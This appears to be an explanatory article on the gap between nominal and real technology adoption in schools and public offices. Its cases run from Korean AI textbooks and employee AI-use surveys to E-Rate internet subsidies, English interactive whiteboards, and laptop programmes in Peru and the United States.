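# Reported and actual adoption of AI in public institutions, and what the gap means for diffusion forecasts

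## What counts as adopting a technology

Technology adoption is the process by which people and organisations take up a new tool. Governments measure it to check whether public spending was useful, and economists measure it to forecast how fast a technology will spread and how much it will add to output. Much of the data on schools, universities and government offices comes from the institutions themselves, which report what they have to a ministry or funder. An institution that reports having a technology may only have signed a contract, or most of its staff may use the technology every day.

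Schools can adopt a technology that most of their students don't use, as happened in South Korea in 2025. The Korea Herald reported that by the time the school year began in March, 33% of schools had adopted new textbooks that run on artificial intelligence (AI). Government auditors later found that by the end of May, an average of 8.1% of students in those schools had used the textbooks on more than ten days and 60% had never opened them, according to Asia Business Daily's *Board of Audit and Inspection*. These figures don't conflict, because the ministry counted schools' decisions to adopt the textbooks and the auditors measured students' use of them.

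### From purchase to results

Researchers who study information technology in organisations long ago stopped treating adoption as a single event. Swanson reviewed their definitions in *How Is an IT Innovation Assimilated* and remarked that "mere adoption does not get it done". One model in that review, by Cooper and Zmud, has six stages: initiation, adoption, adaptation, acceptance, routinisation and infusion, when the technology is embedded in the organisation's work and management systems. Adoption is only the second stage, though most people use the word for the whole process. Fichman and Kemerer, who studied software tools, called the difference over time between the share of organisations that have acquired an innovation and the share that have deployed it the "assimilation gap".

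A plainer chain is enough for schools and offices.

| Step | What has happened | Who usually counts it | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired | The institution has bought, licensed or signed up for the technology | Ministries, funders, vendors | Invoices, contracts, official returns |
| Working | Staff or students can actually reach it | IT departments, inspectors | Installation records, site visits |
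| Used once | Somebody has tried it | Vendors, pollsters | Account activations, "have you ever" questions |
| Used regularly | People use it at some stated frequency | Vendors, auditors, researchers | Usage logs, frequency questions, observation |
| Work changed | Staff do a task differently, or no longer do it | Researchers, now and then | Observation, interviews |
| Better results | Students learn more, or an office does its job better | Researchers, sometimes auditors | Trials and other comparisons |

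Administrative data, which institutions compile about themselves and report upward, often to a funder, mostly cover the top of this table. Usage logs, which record who used the software, when and for how long, cover the middle. Hardly anyone routinely collects figures on the last two steps.

Even acquisition can be counted in different ways. Asia Business Daily's *17% of Schools Nationwide Have Adopted AI Textbooks* reported that two weeks before the Korean term began, the adoption rate for the textbooks was 17%, or 30% if schools that only planned to choose them were included. Delivery records also do not show whether people use a tool once they have it. Gallup, the American polling company, found that many employees with access to AI do not use it because they cannot see how it applies to their work.

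"Regular" use is the step whose definition varies most. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of 23,717 American employees from February 2026. Half used AI in their job at least a few times a year, 28% used it a few times a week or more, and 13% used it daily. Separately, 41% said their organisation had integrated AI tools. A newspaper could accurately report any of these four figures as "the AI adoption rate". The figure for public employees also depends on the threshold. In the last quarter of 2025, 43% used AI at least a few times a year and 21% used it daily or several times a week, according to Smart Cities Dive. By August 2026, the share of all American employees using AI at least a few times a week had risen to 32%, and the share using it daily had risen to 16% (Gallup, 2026).

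Institutions may not measure the last step at all, even when they spend heavily. Austria's education ministry paid out €140.88 million between January 2021 and August 2023 under a plan to give pupils and teachers devices and improve school networks. The Austrian Court of Audit's *8-Point Plan for Digital Learning* (2024) found that the ministry had no indicators for checking whether the measures had succeeded.

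Nominal adoption is adoption as counted by purchases, installations, licences, enrolments or official reports. Real adoption is regular use of the technology in the institution's actual work. There is no standard threshold for "regular", so a figure for real adoption means little unless the reader knows whether it is based on use every day, every week or on ten days in a term. Intensity of use is the share of a user's time or tasks that involves the technology. Hidden use is use by individual staff or students of a technology that the institution has not formally adopted, or use that the institution does not record.

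### One hundred schools

Suppose a ministry offers to pay for an AI tutoring program, and 100 schools are eligible. Each school has 40 teachers, and each teacher gives 20 lessons a week.

Suppose 90 of 100 schools sign up for an AI program. The accounts and network work in 72 schools, and at least one teacher has logged in at 60. At 25, a group of teachers uses the program every week, and at 8 of those the mathematics department has rebuilt its homework around it. The adoption rate could be 90%, 72%, 60%, 25% or 8%, depending on which of these counts as adoption. The number of schools where the program helped students learn more is harder to determine, because scores rise and fall for many reasons. Estimating it would require comparing the 8 schools, or preferably the 25, with similar schools that didn't use the program.

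The adoption rate also depends on which schools the denominator includes. The 25 schools that use the program regularly are 25% of all the schools, 28% of those that signed up, and 35% of those where the program works. A vendor will probably prefer the last figure because it is the highest.

If 8 teachers in each of the 25 schools use the program weekly, the adoption rate among teachers is 200 out of 4,000, or 5%. If each of them uses it in 2 of their 20 weekly lessons, the program is used in 400 of the 80,000 lessons taught each week, or 0.5%. The ministry's 90% is for the same schools in the same week. Multiplying an estimated benefit per lesson by 90% instead of 0.5% would overstate the total effect by a factor of 180.

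Finally, suppose another 1,000 teachers, spread over all 100 schools, use a free chatbot every week to prepare lessons and have told nobody. A survey that asks teachers whether they use AI for work at least weekly would now find that 30% do, which is six times the share who use the official program and a third of the official adoption rate. These teachers became regular users without their schools ever acquiring the chatbot.

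### Why the gap may be wide in public institutions

In a small private firm, the person who pays for a tool often also uses it and notices if it sits idle. In public institutions, the buyer and the user tend to be different people. In December 2026, for example, South Korea's education ministry announced that from March 2027 it would give university students free access to paid versions of generative AI services, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images on request (The Korea Times, *Gov't to provide free access to paid versions of generative AI services*, 2026). A count of subscriptions will be available before anyone knows whether students are using them.

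Funders also tend to earmark money for things that are easy to invoice. Japan's 2024 budget included about ¥1.6 billion to buy digital English textbooks for every elementary and junior high school, for pupils from the fifth year of elementary school upward. The Ministry of Finance's *デジタル教科書普及促進事業*, a review of that programme, compared the spending with results from the education ministry's own trial, in which 18% of teachers said they used the digital English textbook in every lesson. For mathematics the share was 13% in elementary schools and 8% in junior high schools. These figures leave out teachers who used the textbooks less often, such as once a week. Still, the finance ministry concluded that schools were not making adequate use of the textbooks. Schools have no reason to turn down money they can spend only on textbooks, whether or not their teachers plan to use them.

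Public institutions rarely lose users when a purchase sits idle. A restaurant that buys a useless oven may lose diners to a competitor with a better one, but pupils mostly stay at the school they attend, and a resident cannot take a planning application to a different council.

Organisations also benefit from looking modern. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, gave the classic account of why. They distinguished an organisation's formal structure, the blueprint of offices, programmes and policies, from what its people do all day. The usual theory held that organisations build formal structures because these coordinate work efficiently. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations also adopt what society expects a proper organisation to have, whether or not it helps. Technologies were among their examples. They wrote that accepted techniques mark an organisation as "appropriate,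 rational, and modern" and protect it against charges of negligence, regardless of efficiency. An organisation that conforms gains legitimacy, which brings money and better odds of survival.

Conforming creates a problem because general rules fit particular work badly. A curriculum that a government prescribes may not suit the children in the room, and close checking would only put the mismatch on public record. So, on this account, organisations decouple, which means they keep the formal structure, let the work depart from it and inspect lightly. Managers delegate to professionals and assume that everyone is acting in good faith. Accrediting agencies, boards and government departments go along with this because accepting the official categories at face value is easier than checking what lies behind them. Meyer and Rowan thought good faith might be the best way to get people's best efforts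 in an awkward position, and they did not regard any of this as fraud.

They expected the pattern to be strongest where outputs are hard to appraise, such as in schools, research units and government bureaucracies. They described American school districts as near monopolies that governments keep funding almost automatically, whether or not the schools educate anyone. It follows fairly clearly that schools will acquire a new classroom technology, put it in the development plan, and not look very closely at what happens next.

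The 1977 article is theory with illustrations, and it doesn't measure how much anybody used anything. It can explain why a gap between reported and actual use would persist, but not how wide the gap is. It also notes, as an exception, that state governments often insisted on evaluating special funds they had created in education and welfare, while they left routinely funded programmes alone. New technology often arrives through special funds, so it may get more scrutiny than the theory first suggests. The South Korean parliament, for instance, asked for the audit of the AI textbooks.

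Organisations outside government also buy technology they don't use. In a study Swanson reviewed, Fichman and Kemerer compared three software technologies and found a pronounced gap between acquisition and deployment for computer-aided software engineering tools, which are meant to automate parts of software development. Public bodies are also not always quicker than private firms to say they have modernised. In Gallup's late-2025 figures, 37% of public employees said their organisation had a clear AI strategy, compared with 53% in the private sector. It is a reasonable hypothesis that the gap is wider in public institutions than in private ones, based mainly on the missing link between buyers and users and the absence of customers.

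### Use without adoption

Decoupling also allows the reverse. If nobody looks closely at the work, staff can take up tools that appear in no plan. Interactive whiteboards and laptops cost too much for this to happen widely, but a chatbot is free or cheap, needs no installation and works on a phone.

The best evidence that AI use among public employees is more common than adoption by their organisations comes from a survey of 3,362 public employees in ten countries in March 2025. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) found that 65% of respondents in the European Union had used generative AI at work, while 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. In Britain the figures were 55% and 36%. Among people working in education in the EU, 86% had used some form of AI and 22% said their organisation had adopted it.

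The 65% of EU respondents who had used generative AI include people who tried a chatbot and gave it up, and the 19% who reported organisational adoption could report only what they knew of their employer's decisions. Respondents came from Prolific, a paid survey website, and may well be keener on technology than their colleagues. The gap remains even if only regular users are counted. Across the regions, between 65% and 80% of generative AI users reported daily or weekly use. At the bottom of that range, roughly 42% of the EU respondents would be regular users, more than double the share who reported organisational adoption.

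A 2026 survey of 1,659 South Korean teachers found that 62.9% used generative AI in teaching and assessment (Financial News, *6 out of 10 teachers use generative AI*, 2026). The result does not show how often they used it or how much of the use was hidden. It does suggest that teachers did not neglect the official AI textbooks out of a general dislike of AI.

Some of this use is kept secret. Thomson Reuters reported that about 27% of government professionals admit to using AI tools their organisation has not sanctioned, compared with 34% of professionals across industries. An Australian federal government report, covered in Startup Daily's *around a quarter of workers are using 'shadow AI'*, put the share of workers using AI without their manager's knowledge at between 21% and 27%. Asked why, people said that using AI felt like cheating or that they feared looking lazy. People with these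 worries may also hide their use from pollsters, so figures like these are more likely to be too low than too high.

Hidden use can also make later official figures misleading. When an employer buys licences for a tool that staff already use on private accounts, nominal adoption may jump from zero to all staff in a week while the work itself changes little. This would look like very fast diffusion, even though the tool had already spread without being recorded.

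### What each kind of evidence can detect

Purchase and installation counts have the widest reach, covering whole countries year after year, but they don't show whether anyone uses the technology in the classroom. Where institutions fill in the forms themselves, the answers may also be unreliable. *The binding constraint on AI in education is not technology*, a blog post by a World Bank director, suggests that principals would report more honestly if they could send a voice note instead of copying last month's template. This is an aside and not a finding, but copying old answers is a familiar way of filling in forms. When money depends on the answer, an independent survey of the same institutions can show whether the official figure is too high.

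Classroom observers can see whether a teacher uses a computer and what for, but only in the rooms they visit, and their presence may alter the lesson. Usage logs cover every user of a given system and do not depend on memory or candour, but they do not record the use of other systems. Unless a log also records time, a thirty-second login may look the same as a lesson's worth of work. Network records can catch some of what product logs miss, but not what people do on their personal phones. In *Fault Lines* (2026), an interview study of AI in British public bodies, one participant described traffic from a council to ChatGPT from well over a thousand users a month.

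Surveys are the main way to detect hidden use and to ask how often people use a technology, but their results depend on who answers and what they are willing to admit. Randomised trials, which assign the technology by chance, are the strongest way to find out whether it improved results. But a trial usually involves a modest number of volunteers with more training and support than an ordinary school or office will get, so a good result is weak evidence of how many institutions would keep using the tool after the researchers leave.

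## Purchase and installation counts: school internet and interactive whiteboards

Ministries usually know how much equipment schools have acquired, because they paid for it. Two programmes show how useful such counts are. The United States began subsidising internet connections for schools in 1998, and England paid for interactive whiteboards in the 2000s. These are large touch-sensitive boards, linked to a computer and projector, on which teachers can write, show slides and drag objects. The equipment arrived quickly in both countries, but only in England did anyone look closely at how teachers then used it.

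### The E-Rate discount

The American programme, the E-Rate (education rate), began with the 1996 overhaul of telecommunications law and was funded by a tax on long-distance telephone service. By 2000–01 it was spending $2.1 billion a year, compared with the roughly $3.3 billion that all public schools had spent on computers, software, training and networks in 1999.

The E-Rate gave schools a discount of between 20% and 90% on approved services and equipment, such as internet access, wiring and routers. This discount rose with the share of pupils who qualified for subsidised school lunches, the usual American measure of poverty, and rural schools got slightly more. An urban school where 35% to 49% of pupils qualified had a 60% discount, so $1,000 of wiring cost it $400. Where more than 75% qualified, the same wiring cost $100. Supporters thought schools would buy only what they valued if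 they had to pay part of the bill.

Schools were already going online without the E-Rate subsidy, which makes its effect hard to judge. The national share of classrooms with internet access rose from 3% in 1994 to 15% in 1996, and California's share rose from 17% to 26% in the year before E-Rate funding began. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all the later growth to the subsidy, including any that would have happened anyway.

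Goolsbee and Guryan (2002), in *The Impact of Internet Subsidies in Public Schools*, got round this by using differences in the prices that schools faced. They studied California, the only state with comprehensive records of classroom connections from before the programme. They measured how fast each school's share of connected classrooms grew each year from 1996–97 to 2000–01, and tested whether growth sped up more where the discount was larger. Poor schools had the largest discounts and might have been catching up anyway, so Goolsbee and Guryan also controlled for the share of pupils eligible for subsidised lunches. Equally poor schools could still face different prices, because the discount went up in steps and a district could apply for all its schools at one average rate.

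The subsidy had a large effect on purchases. Goolsbee and Guryan report in *World Wide Wonder?* (Education Next) that ten more percentage points of discount added about 1.36 points a year to the share of classrooms online. At the typical district's discount of 63%, the subsidy added about 8.6 points a year, or 26 points over three years. By 2000–01, 66% of classrooms had internet access, and without the subsidy about 40% would have had it. According to Gorman's *Government Internet Subsidies and Student Achievement* (2003), the average school had 24.4 connected classrooms, 66% more than the 14.7 predicted without the subsidy. Goolsbee and Guryan (2006) revised that increase to 68% in the published version.

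The share of California classrooms with internet connections grew by 40 points after 1997–98. The subsidy caused about 26 of those points, and schools would have managed the other 14 without it. The gap between rich and poor schools also closed. In 1996–97 the most affluent schools had connected about half their classrooms, while the poorest had connected 8%. By 2000 some poorer districts had more connections than wealthier ones.

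Goolsbee and Guryan found no statistically significant effect on scores in the Stanford Achievement Test, which California gave its pupils in six subjects. They looked at each school's average score and at the shares of pupils above two national cut-offs. For a typical district, they could rule out with 95% confidence a gain of a tenth of a standard deviation, roughly enough to move a pupil from the 50th to the 54th percentile. The estimates were smaller when they allowed two years for the technology to take effect.

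This null result is a little weaker than it sounds. The limit of a tenth applies to the subsidy's effect on a whole school, but the subsidy connected only about a quarter of the classrooms. If all the benefit went to pupils in those rooms, their gain could have been nearly four times that limit and still fit the estimate. High schools also responded less to the discount, so the lack of change in dropout rates and university entry is only weak evidence that the connections had no effect.

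The bigger problem is that the study did not measure use. California's records gave the number of connected classrooms but not what happened in them. Goolsbee and Guryan thought it equally plausible that the internet did little for test scores and that "people simply did not use the technology once they got it". In a 1999 federal survey, only a third of teachers said they were well prepared to use computers and the internet. The first explanation would be a reason to spend the money elsewhere and the second a reason to train teachers, but the number of connected classrooms is consistent with both.

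Later studies of the E-Rate also found little link between the subsidies and student performance. Wallsten, in *Do Broadband Subsidies for Schools Improve Students Performance*, described the link between the subsidies and Florida schools' official grades in 2016–2019 as "minuscule at best". Hazlett, Schwall and Wallsten found no significant correlation between E-Rate money and scores on the SAT, a university entrance test, according to *Are slow internet connections holding back American schools?* Lack of practice with the internet was a less convincing explanation by then than in 1999, though these studies also measured subsidies rather than use.

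### England buys whiteboards

According to *The Impact of Interactive Whiteboards on Classroom Interaction and Learning*, English policymakers hoped that whiteboards would bring technology into ordinary lessons and support "whole class interactive teaching", the method they were promoting to raise standards. One scheme put boards into the mathematics, science and English departments of London secondary schools. The expansion phase of the Primary Schools Whiteboard Project gave £10 million in 2003–04 to primary schools in 21 local authorities.

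*Evaluation of the Primary Schools Whiteboard Expansion Project* (Somekh, Haldane and colleagues, 2007) found that by November 2004 the funding for primary schools had paid for only half of the interactive whiteboards in the project's schools. Schools and local authorities had paid for the rest from their own budgets. Across England, the share of primary schools with no interactive whiteboard fell from 37% in 2004 to 6% by July 2005, and at the end of 2005 the average primary school had 6.4 of them. Installers could barely keep up with demand, and in most of the schools the evaluators visited, they had fixed the boards too high for the youngest children to reach.

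Unlike the E-Rate, the primary scheme had no accompanying study that separated its effect from what schools would have bought anyway. Schools put in their own money, which suggests they wanted the boards, but not necessarily for teaching. A school that buys whiteboards to look modern, as Meyer and Rowan's theory would predict, also spends its own money.

### What teachers did with the boards

Gemma Moss and colleagues evaluated the London scheme for the education department in 2007. For detailed studies of nine school departments, researchers observed and filmed teachers taking a class through a topic, collected what the teachers put on the board and interviewed them. *Teachers’ Pedagogic Design of Digital Interactive Whiteboard Materials* (2008), by project director Carey Jewitt, describes some of this work. It reports that teachers were using a whiteboard in nearly half of mathematics,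 science and English lessons in London schools, which is a lot for equipment bought recently.

Three lessons that Jewitt chose as typical of the range show how differently teachers used whiteboards. In one, on the angles of polygons, the teacher wrote formulas on the board by hand while pupils copied them into exercise books. He used the board to draw straight lines and go back to earlier screens, but otherwise used it like a blackboard. Another teacher taught the same topic by moving quickly through 11 prepared slides. Pupils came up to drag answers into place, but the answers were already on the board. In an algebra lesson, the teacher stood at the back while pupils used handheld slates to rearrange coloured shapes on the board and explained aloud what they were doing. Only the algebra lesson comes close to what policymakers had in mind, but all three would be counted the same in a tally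 of installations, or even of lessons with a whiteboard.

The teachers' magazine Tes reported in *Whiteboards no help* that pupils in some London classrooms became spectators, and that some teachers focused more on the technology than on what pupils should be learning.

The primary evaluation followed schools for longer. Somekh and colleagues surveyed two teachers in each project school and visited ten schools two or three times between February 2005 and April 2006. They filmed four lessons on each visit, and the teachers logged their whiteboard use for the two weeks before it. At first, almost all teachers used the new board like the old one. After eighteen months, most teachers in the visited schools were highly competent at the basics, but only those with continuing training had advanced skills.

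In a second phase, the evaluators watched nine teachers who had used the boards for more than two years and found that new practices had become routine. They picked these nine because their classes' results had departed from the general trend, so the findings don't establish what most experienced teachers do.

### Results in tests

In London, Moss and colleagues found no effect on pupils' results in the first year after departments were fully equipped. They said they would not expect one so early.

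Somekh and colleagues had more time and more pupils, with 4,116 aged up to 11 and 3,156 aged up to 7 in 20 local authorities. The scheme had prompted schools to buy so many boards that only eight of the 57 classes of older pupils in the first phase had none, so the evaluators had to recruit more schools from outside the scheme for comparison. They then related each pupil's progress between national tests to the number of months the pupil's class had had a board, allowing for earlier results, sex, term of birth, poverty and special educational needs.

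The clearest gains were in mathematics among the older pupils. After two years with a whiteboard, boys who had started with high scores were about five months ahead of similar boys without one. Boys who had started with average scores were nearly three months ahead, and girls with average scores were two and a half months ahead. Pupils who had started with low scores gained nothing in the combined data, although they seemed to gain in the later of the two year groups. There was no significant effect in English. In science, the later year group showed gains, with low-attaining boys seven and a half months ahead, but no trend was statistically significant when the evaluators pooled both year groups. The pooled sample included only 170 low-attaining boys.

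The mathematics gains are worth having if the whiteboards caused them, but the evaluation leaves that uncertain. Schools chose when to install boards and in which classes, and the classes equipped early may also have had keener teachers. The evaluators tested boys and girls at three levels of attainment, in several subjects and two year groups, and that many comparisons will produce some significant results by chance. They also noted that in an earlier pilot the first year's gains had disappeared by the second. They measured exposure in months of access, which, like the E-Rate figures, doesn't show actual use. Although they hadn't asked, they had the "overwhelming impression" that teachers switched the boards on in the morning and left them on all day.

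### From new equipment to furniture

Surveys over the next few years reported that whiteboards were in regular use. *Harnessing Technology Schools Survey 2007* (2008), from Becta, the government agency for educational technology, described them as "present and widely used in most schools". The following year, *Harnessing Technology*, from the National Foundation for Educational Research, found that schools used technology such as whiteboards mainly for presentation and less to make lessons more interactive. In 2010, whiteboards were still among the devices teachers had most access to, according to Becta's *Harnessing Technology Schools Survey* (2010).

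The most recent figures come from IFF Research's *Technology in Schools survey* (2025), a study for the Department for Education that covers 1,211 teachers in English state schools, who answered between January and May 2025. It found that 86% of teachers used interactive whiteboards in their lessons at least sometimes, and another 3% used them rarely. TechRound, a British news site, reported the combined 89% as the share who used them "at least sometimes".

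| How often teachers used an interactive whiteboard in lessons, 2025 | Share of teachers |
|---|---|
| A lot of the time | 77% |
| Sometimes | 9% |
| Rarely | 3% |
| Not at all | 7% |
| School does not have one | 4% |

The correction is small because most of these teachers use a whiteboard "a lot of the time", the top of the scale. Real adoption is 77% by that measure, and only 7% of teachers have a board in the school and never use it. The gap between having and using is very narrow compared with the gap for the Korean AI textbooks. It is widest in secondary schools, where 80% of teachers used a whiteboard at all and 7% had none. In primary schools, 98% used one and 1% had none.

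Even if schools bought interactive whiteboards because money was available, the evidence suggests that teachers used them. London teachers were using the boards in nearly half of their core lessons within a few years of the funding, and twenty years later most teachers use them constantly. In 2005, however, teachers were writing on them as they had on ordinary boards.

Nominal adoption turned into frequent use, but frequent use changed teaching less than policymakers hoped. The evidence for frequent use is strong. The evidence that the effect on learning stayed small is thinner. It consists of one year's null result in London and some uneven gains in primary schools that may not be causal, with no comparable evidence from the years since. The 2025 survey doesn't settle the question. In it, 53% of teachers said that technology had improved attainment over the previous three years, but they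 were giving an opinion about all school technology together, and a third of teachers said they did not evaluate the technology they used. The survey also doesn't show what teachers do with the boards, so a teacher who projects a worksheet all day and one who teaches like Jewitt's algebra teacher would both tick "a lot of the time".

Interactive whiteboards came into routine use, when so many other purchases don't, probably largely because teachers didn't have to change anything to use them. They suited teaching from the front, which government strategies already required in primary schools. In many classrooms they also replaced the old board, so teachers had nowhere else to write for the class. Frequent use is therefore weaker evidence that teachers value the whiteboards than it would be for a tool they could ignore. Devices for pupils require more work from teachers, who have to plan lessons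 around them. In the 2025 survey, among teachers who used computers or tablets in their lessons, 79% in primary schools and 69% in secondary schools said that pupils used such devices in about a quarter of lessons at most.

### What a count of equipment can show

Equipment counts are good evidence of when and where schools bought equipment. They showed that the E-Rate reached poor schools, and that English primary schools went from partly to almost wholly equipped in about a year. They also put an upper limit on use of the official equipment, because teachers can't use a board their school doesn't have. Where prices vary between schools, as they did under the E-Rate, a researcher can use counts to estimate how many purchases the subsidy caused.

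Adoption figures depend on the unit counted. In 2000–01, 85% of California schools had at least one connected classroom, while 66% of classrooms were connected. A steep rise in purchases can also lead to quite different outcomes. Whiteboard purchases were followed by heavy use, but even the researchers who studied E-Rate most closely could not tell from its count whether teachers used the internet at all.

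Earmarked money can also raise a count either because schools buy more or because they report more than they have, and the two look identical on a chart. The growth in the E-Rate figures seems to reflect real purchases. The discount depended on pupils' poverty and the school's location, so a school gained nothing under those rules by exaggerating its number of connected classrooms, though it could have gained by inflating its lunch figures or invoices. Rural schools also had slightly larger discounts but responded much less to them, which Goolsbee and Guryan attribute to higher prices or a lack of fast lines in the countryside. Overstating a figure on a form is as easy in a village as in a city, so if the growth had been mostly invented, rural schools should have reported at least as much of it.

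In England, researchers saw interactive whiteboards on the walls of the few classrooms they visited. Programmes that pay institutions according to the numbers they report give them a much stronger reason to exaggerate.

Schools can also overstate their digital infrastructure when nobody is paying them for the answer. In the 2025 survey, 101 heads of school IT said that their school met all of the government's standards for digital infrastructure. When IFF Research asked them about particular items in those standards, 54% said they had no back-up broadband connection, and 30% said their main network switches had no emergency power supply. Some may have misunderstood the standards, and IT leads in schools often have other jobs as well.

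## Classroom observation and trials: school computers and laptops

The share of American schools with computers rose from 18% in 1981 to 98% in 1991, according to *The Truth About Technology* (Cuban, 1993). Larry Cuban, a Stanford professor who had taught in high schools and run a school district, summed up the decade as "Computer meets classroom; classroom wins." Students who used school computers spent a little more than an hour a week on them, about 4% of teaching time, and some students didn't use them at all.

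In 1991, though, students could hardly have used computers much more than they did, because schools had only one for every 18 students. Cuban's figures imply about 25 hours of teaching a week, so without sharing, each student could have had at most about 1.4 hours. A later report by ETS, an American testing organisation, put the ratio at ten students to a computer, enough for 2.5 hours each. Yet in *High-Tech Schools and Low-Tech Teaching* (1997), Cuban wrote that most students spent less than an hour a week at a keyboard, or 2% to 3% of teaching time. The two estimates don't cover quite the same students, but they suggest that use did not keep up with the supply of machines.

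Enthusiasts blamed the low use of computers in teaching on a lack of machines, training and technical help. Cuban doubted this, because his own university, Stanford, had plenty of all three and its professors rarely taught with computers either. In a mid-1980s study of 125 Stanford professors, 80% used computers to prepare lectures, handouts and exams, but only 10% used them in class. In a 1994 survey of professors who taught undergraduates, 59% said they never used a computer in the classroom and 8% said they often did. Stanford had five centres where consultants offered help, but 70% to 90% of the professors had not used any of them.

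The Stanford figures weaken the case for simply buying more equipment, but they don't rule out a shortage of other resources, such as time. Two-thirds of the professors in the 1994 survey said that lack of time to develop software for their courses was a strong reason for not using computers, and schoolteachers probably have less time than professors.

### Two high schools in Silicon Valley

In *High Access and Low Use of Technologies in High School Classrooms* (2001), Cuban, Kirkpatrick and Peck tested the common assumption that once schools have computers, teachers and students will use them heavily. They studied two Silicon Valley high schools, which they called Flatland and Las Montañas. According to eSchool News' *Arguing about school reforms that go nowhere* (2013), 44% of students at Las Montañas came from low-income families, and the staff wanted to make the school a high-tech magnet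 where students learned by doing projects. The school had ten computer labs.

During the 1998–99 school year, the three researchers interviewed teachers, students and administrators, gave out questionnaires, followed individual students through the school day and watched lessons. Combining methods helps because people misjudge their own habits. A teacher may overestimate how often her class goes to the lab, and a researcher who follows one of her students can see whether the class goes.

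The researchers found that computers were widely available but little used. Cuban also wrote about these schools in his book *Oversold and Underused*. According to Lomicka (2003), in *Review of Oversold and Underused*, he found that computer use in lessons was uneven and intermittent. In two classrooms studied closely, the teacher had one computer and used it mainly to prepare for class. One French teacher in the area used the classroom computer to record grades. Teachers who used computers in lessons mostly taught as before.

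The book covered 11 institutions, from a preschool to Stanford. *This School Bytes!*, a 2002 article by Gottlieb based on an interview with Cuban, reports that well over half of the teachers did not use computers in class, and that fewer than 10% of those who did were serious users. So serious users made up under 5% of all teachers, which matches Cuban's statement that fewer than 5% routinely taught with a computer.

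Cuban chose Silicon Valley because it had plenty of money, machines and enthusiasm for technology. If teachers there seldom used computers in class, teachers elsewhere probably didn't use them much more. This is a reasonable inference for the late 1990s, but 11 institutions in one region aren't enough to estimate a national rate. A survey of principals would have covered more schools but might well have missed the low use. Cuban told Gottlieb that no school in the area could risk saying publicly how little it used its computers.

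### Resistance or good judgement

Many experts blamed low use on teachers, who they said were too old, poorly trained or afraid of computers. Cuban's *The Technology Puzzle* (1999) gives evidence against fear as an explanation. It points out that about seven in ten American teachers had a computer at home, and that they used it to prepare lessons, search the internet and write to colleagues.

Cuban thought teachers' working conditions explained more. A typical high school teacher taught five classes a day of 50 to 55 minutes each, prepared at least three different courses and saw about 140 students. If moving a class to a computer lab and logging in takes ten minutes, a fifth of a 50-minute lesson is gone. The machines were also unreliable. Servers crashed in the middle of lessons, and most schools couldn't afford on-site technical support. Experts kept changing their advice too, urging schools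 to teach programming in the early 1980s, word processing and spreadsheets by the end of the decade, and web pages by the mid-1990s. Officials seldom asked teachers which machines or software would be useful.

Teachers also preferred tools that fitted the lessons they already gave. Cuban argued in 1993 that most adults think of teaching as telling and learning as listening, and that schools separate children by age and cut the day into short periods. He said teachers often use technologies that suit these beliefs and routines, and use others less. The interactive whiteboards that English schools bought a few years later suited both very well.

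Similar equipment could also lead to different use in different schools. Warschauer, Knobel and Stone (2004), in *Technology and Equity in Schooling*, compared five high schools in poor Californian neighbourhoods with three in wealthier ones. Both groups had similar numbers of students per computer, but the poorer schools had patchier support for teachers, more students without regular access to a computer at home, and more pressure to raise test scores. These conditions shaped how teachers used the computers. The researchers watched 64 teachers for a total of 115 hours. They chose teachers who already taught with technology and visited when those teachers were using it, so the study doesn't show how common computer use was.

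A ministry might train or pressure teachers who are resisting computers, but if teachers have good reasons not to use them, it should first fix the machines, the software or the timetable. The evidence on home computers and working conditions favours good reasons over fear as the explanation. But anyone can call a teacher's choice sensible after the fact, and a choice that makes the teacher's day manageable may still disadvantage students. Cuban's book considered three explanations: that change is simply slow, that the history and setting of teaching hold it back, and that teachers choose freely but within limits set by their institutions. He did not fully endorse any of them.

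Interviews and observation can't show whether students lose anything when teachers don't use computers. Trials that give computers to randomly chosen schools provide better evidence.

### One Laptop per Child in Peru

One Laptop per Child was a project to give children in poorer countries their own cheap, sturdy laptops. *Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised evaluation of the project in 318 primary schools in rural Peru. Because schools were chosen at random to receive laptops, keener teachers are unlikely to explain later differences between schools, whereas they might in the English whiteboard evaluation.

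The programme raised the number of computers per student from 0.12 to 1.18. After 15 months, students were using computers much more at school and at home, but their mathematics and language scores had not improved. The working-paper version, *Technology and Child Development* (2012), reported some gains in general cognitive skills.

Researchers in the E-Rate studies could not tell whether anyone had used the new connections. In Peru, students did use the laptops, so unused machines can't fully explain why test scores stayed flat.

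*Laptops in the long run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) extended the evaluation to 531 rural primary schools and ten years of official records. The schools with laptops did no better academically, and there was some evidence that fewer of their students moved up a grade on time. The researchers also followed individual students and found that those from laptop schools were no more likely to finish primary or secondary school or to enter university, and performed no better in secondary school. The laptops improved students' computer skills but not their cognitive skills, so the early gains may have faded or may never have been real.

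In the follow-up, Cueto and colleagues also found that teachers' digital skills hadn't improved despite some training, and that teachers made limited use of technology in class. The programme had given these schools more than one computer per student, but adoption, measured by what teachers did in lessons, was still low.

People on both sides of the argument about teachers can cite this result. If supplying laptops doesn't raise scores, teachers who ignore them may not be holding students back much. Cueto and colleagues concluded instead that teachers needed more help teaching with the laptops. In *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, a short brief on the research, they called for work on building technology into everyday teaching on a large scale. The trial can't decide between these views because it varied whether schools got laptops, not how well teachers could use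 them. It measured the effect of a government supplying computers and modest training to poor rural schools. Governments often make roughly that decision, but the result is weaker evidence about schools with good technical support and confident teachers.

### A laptop for every student in the United States

American schools tried the same idea with more support. Maine began one of the first large one-to-one programmes in 2002. In these programmes, every student and teacher has an internet-connected device in the classroom and ideally at home, according to an Abell Foundation review. The foundation judged it questionable whether using laptops in schools raised achievement.

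A few years later, a Texas pilot gave a laptop to every student and teacher in 21 middle schools with many disadvantaged students, along with wireless internet, teaching materials, training and technical help. A count of laptops would have put adoption at about 100% from the start, but evaluators also scored how fully each school put the programme into practice. Over three years, no more than a quarter of the schools, or of the classrooms in the main subjects, reached a level they considered substantial. Teachers' use in class rose slightly, while students' access and use fell.

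In Texas, teachers' use of the laptops in class mostly did not predict test results, but students who used them more outside school, for homework and learning games, scored higher in reading and mathematics. This doesn't show that the laptops helped, because hard-working students probably do more homework with or without a laptop.

### Las Montañas ten years later

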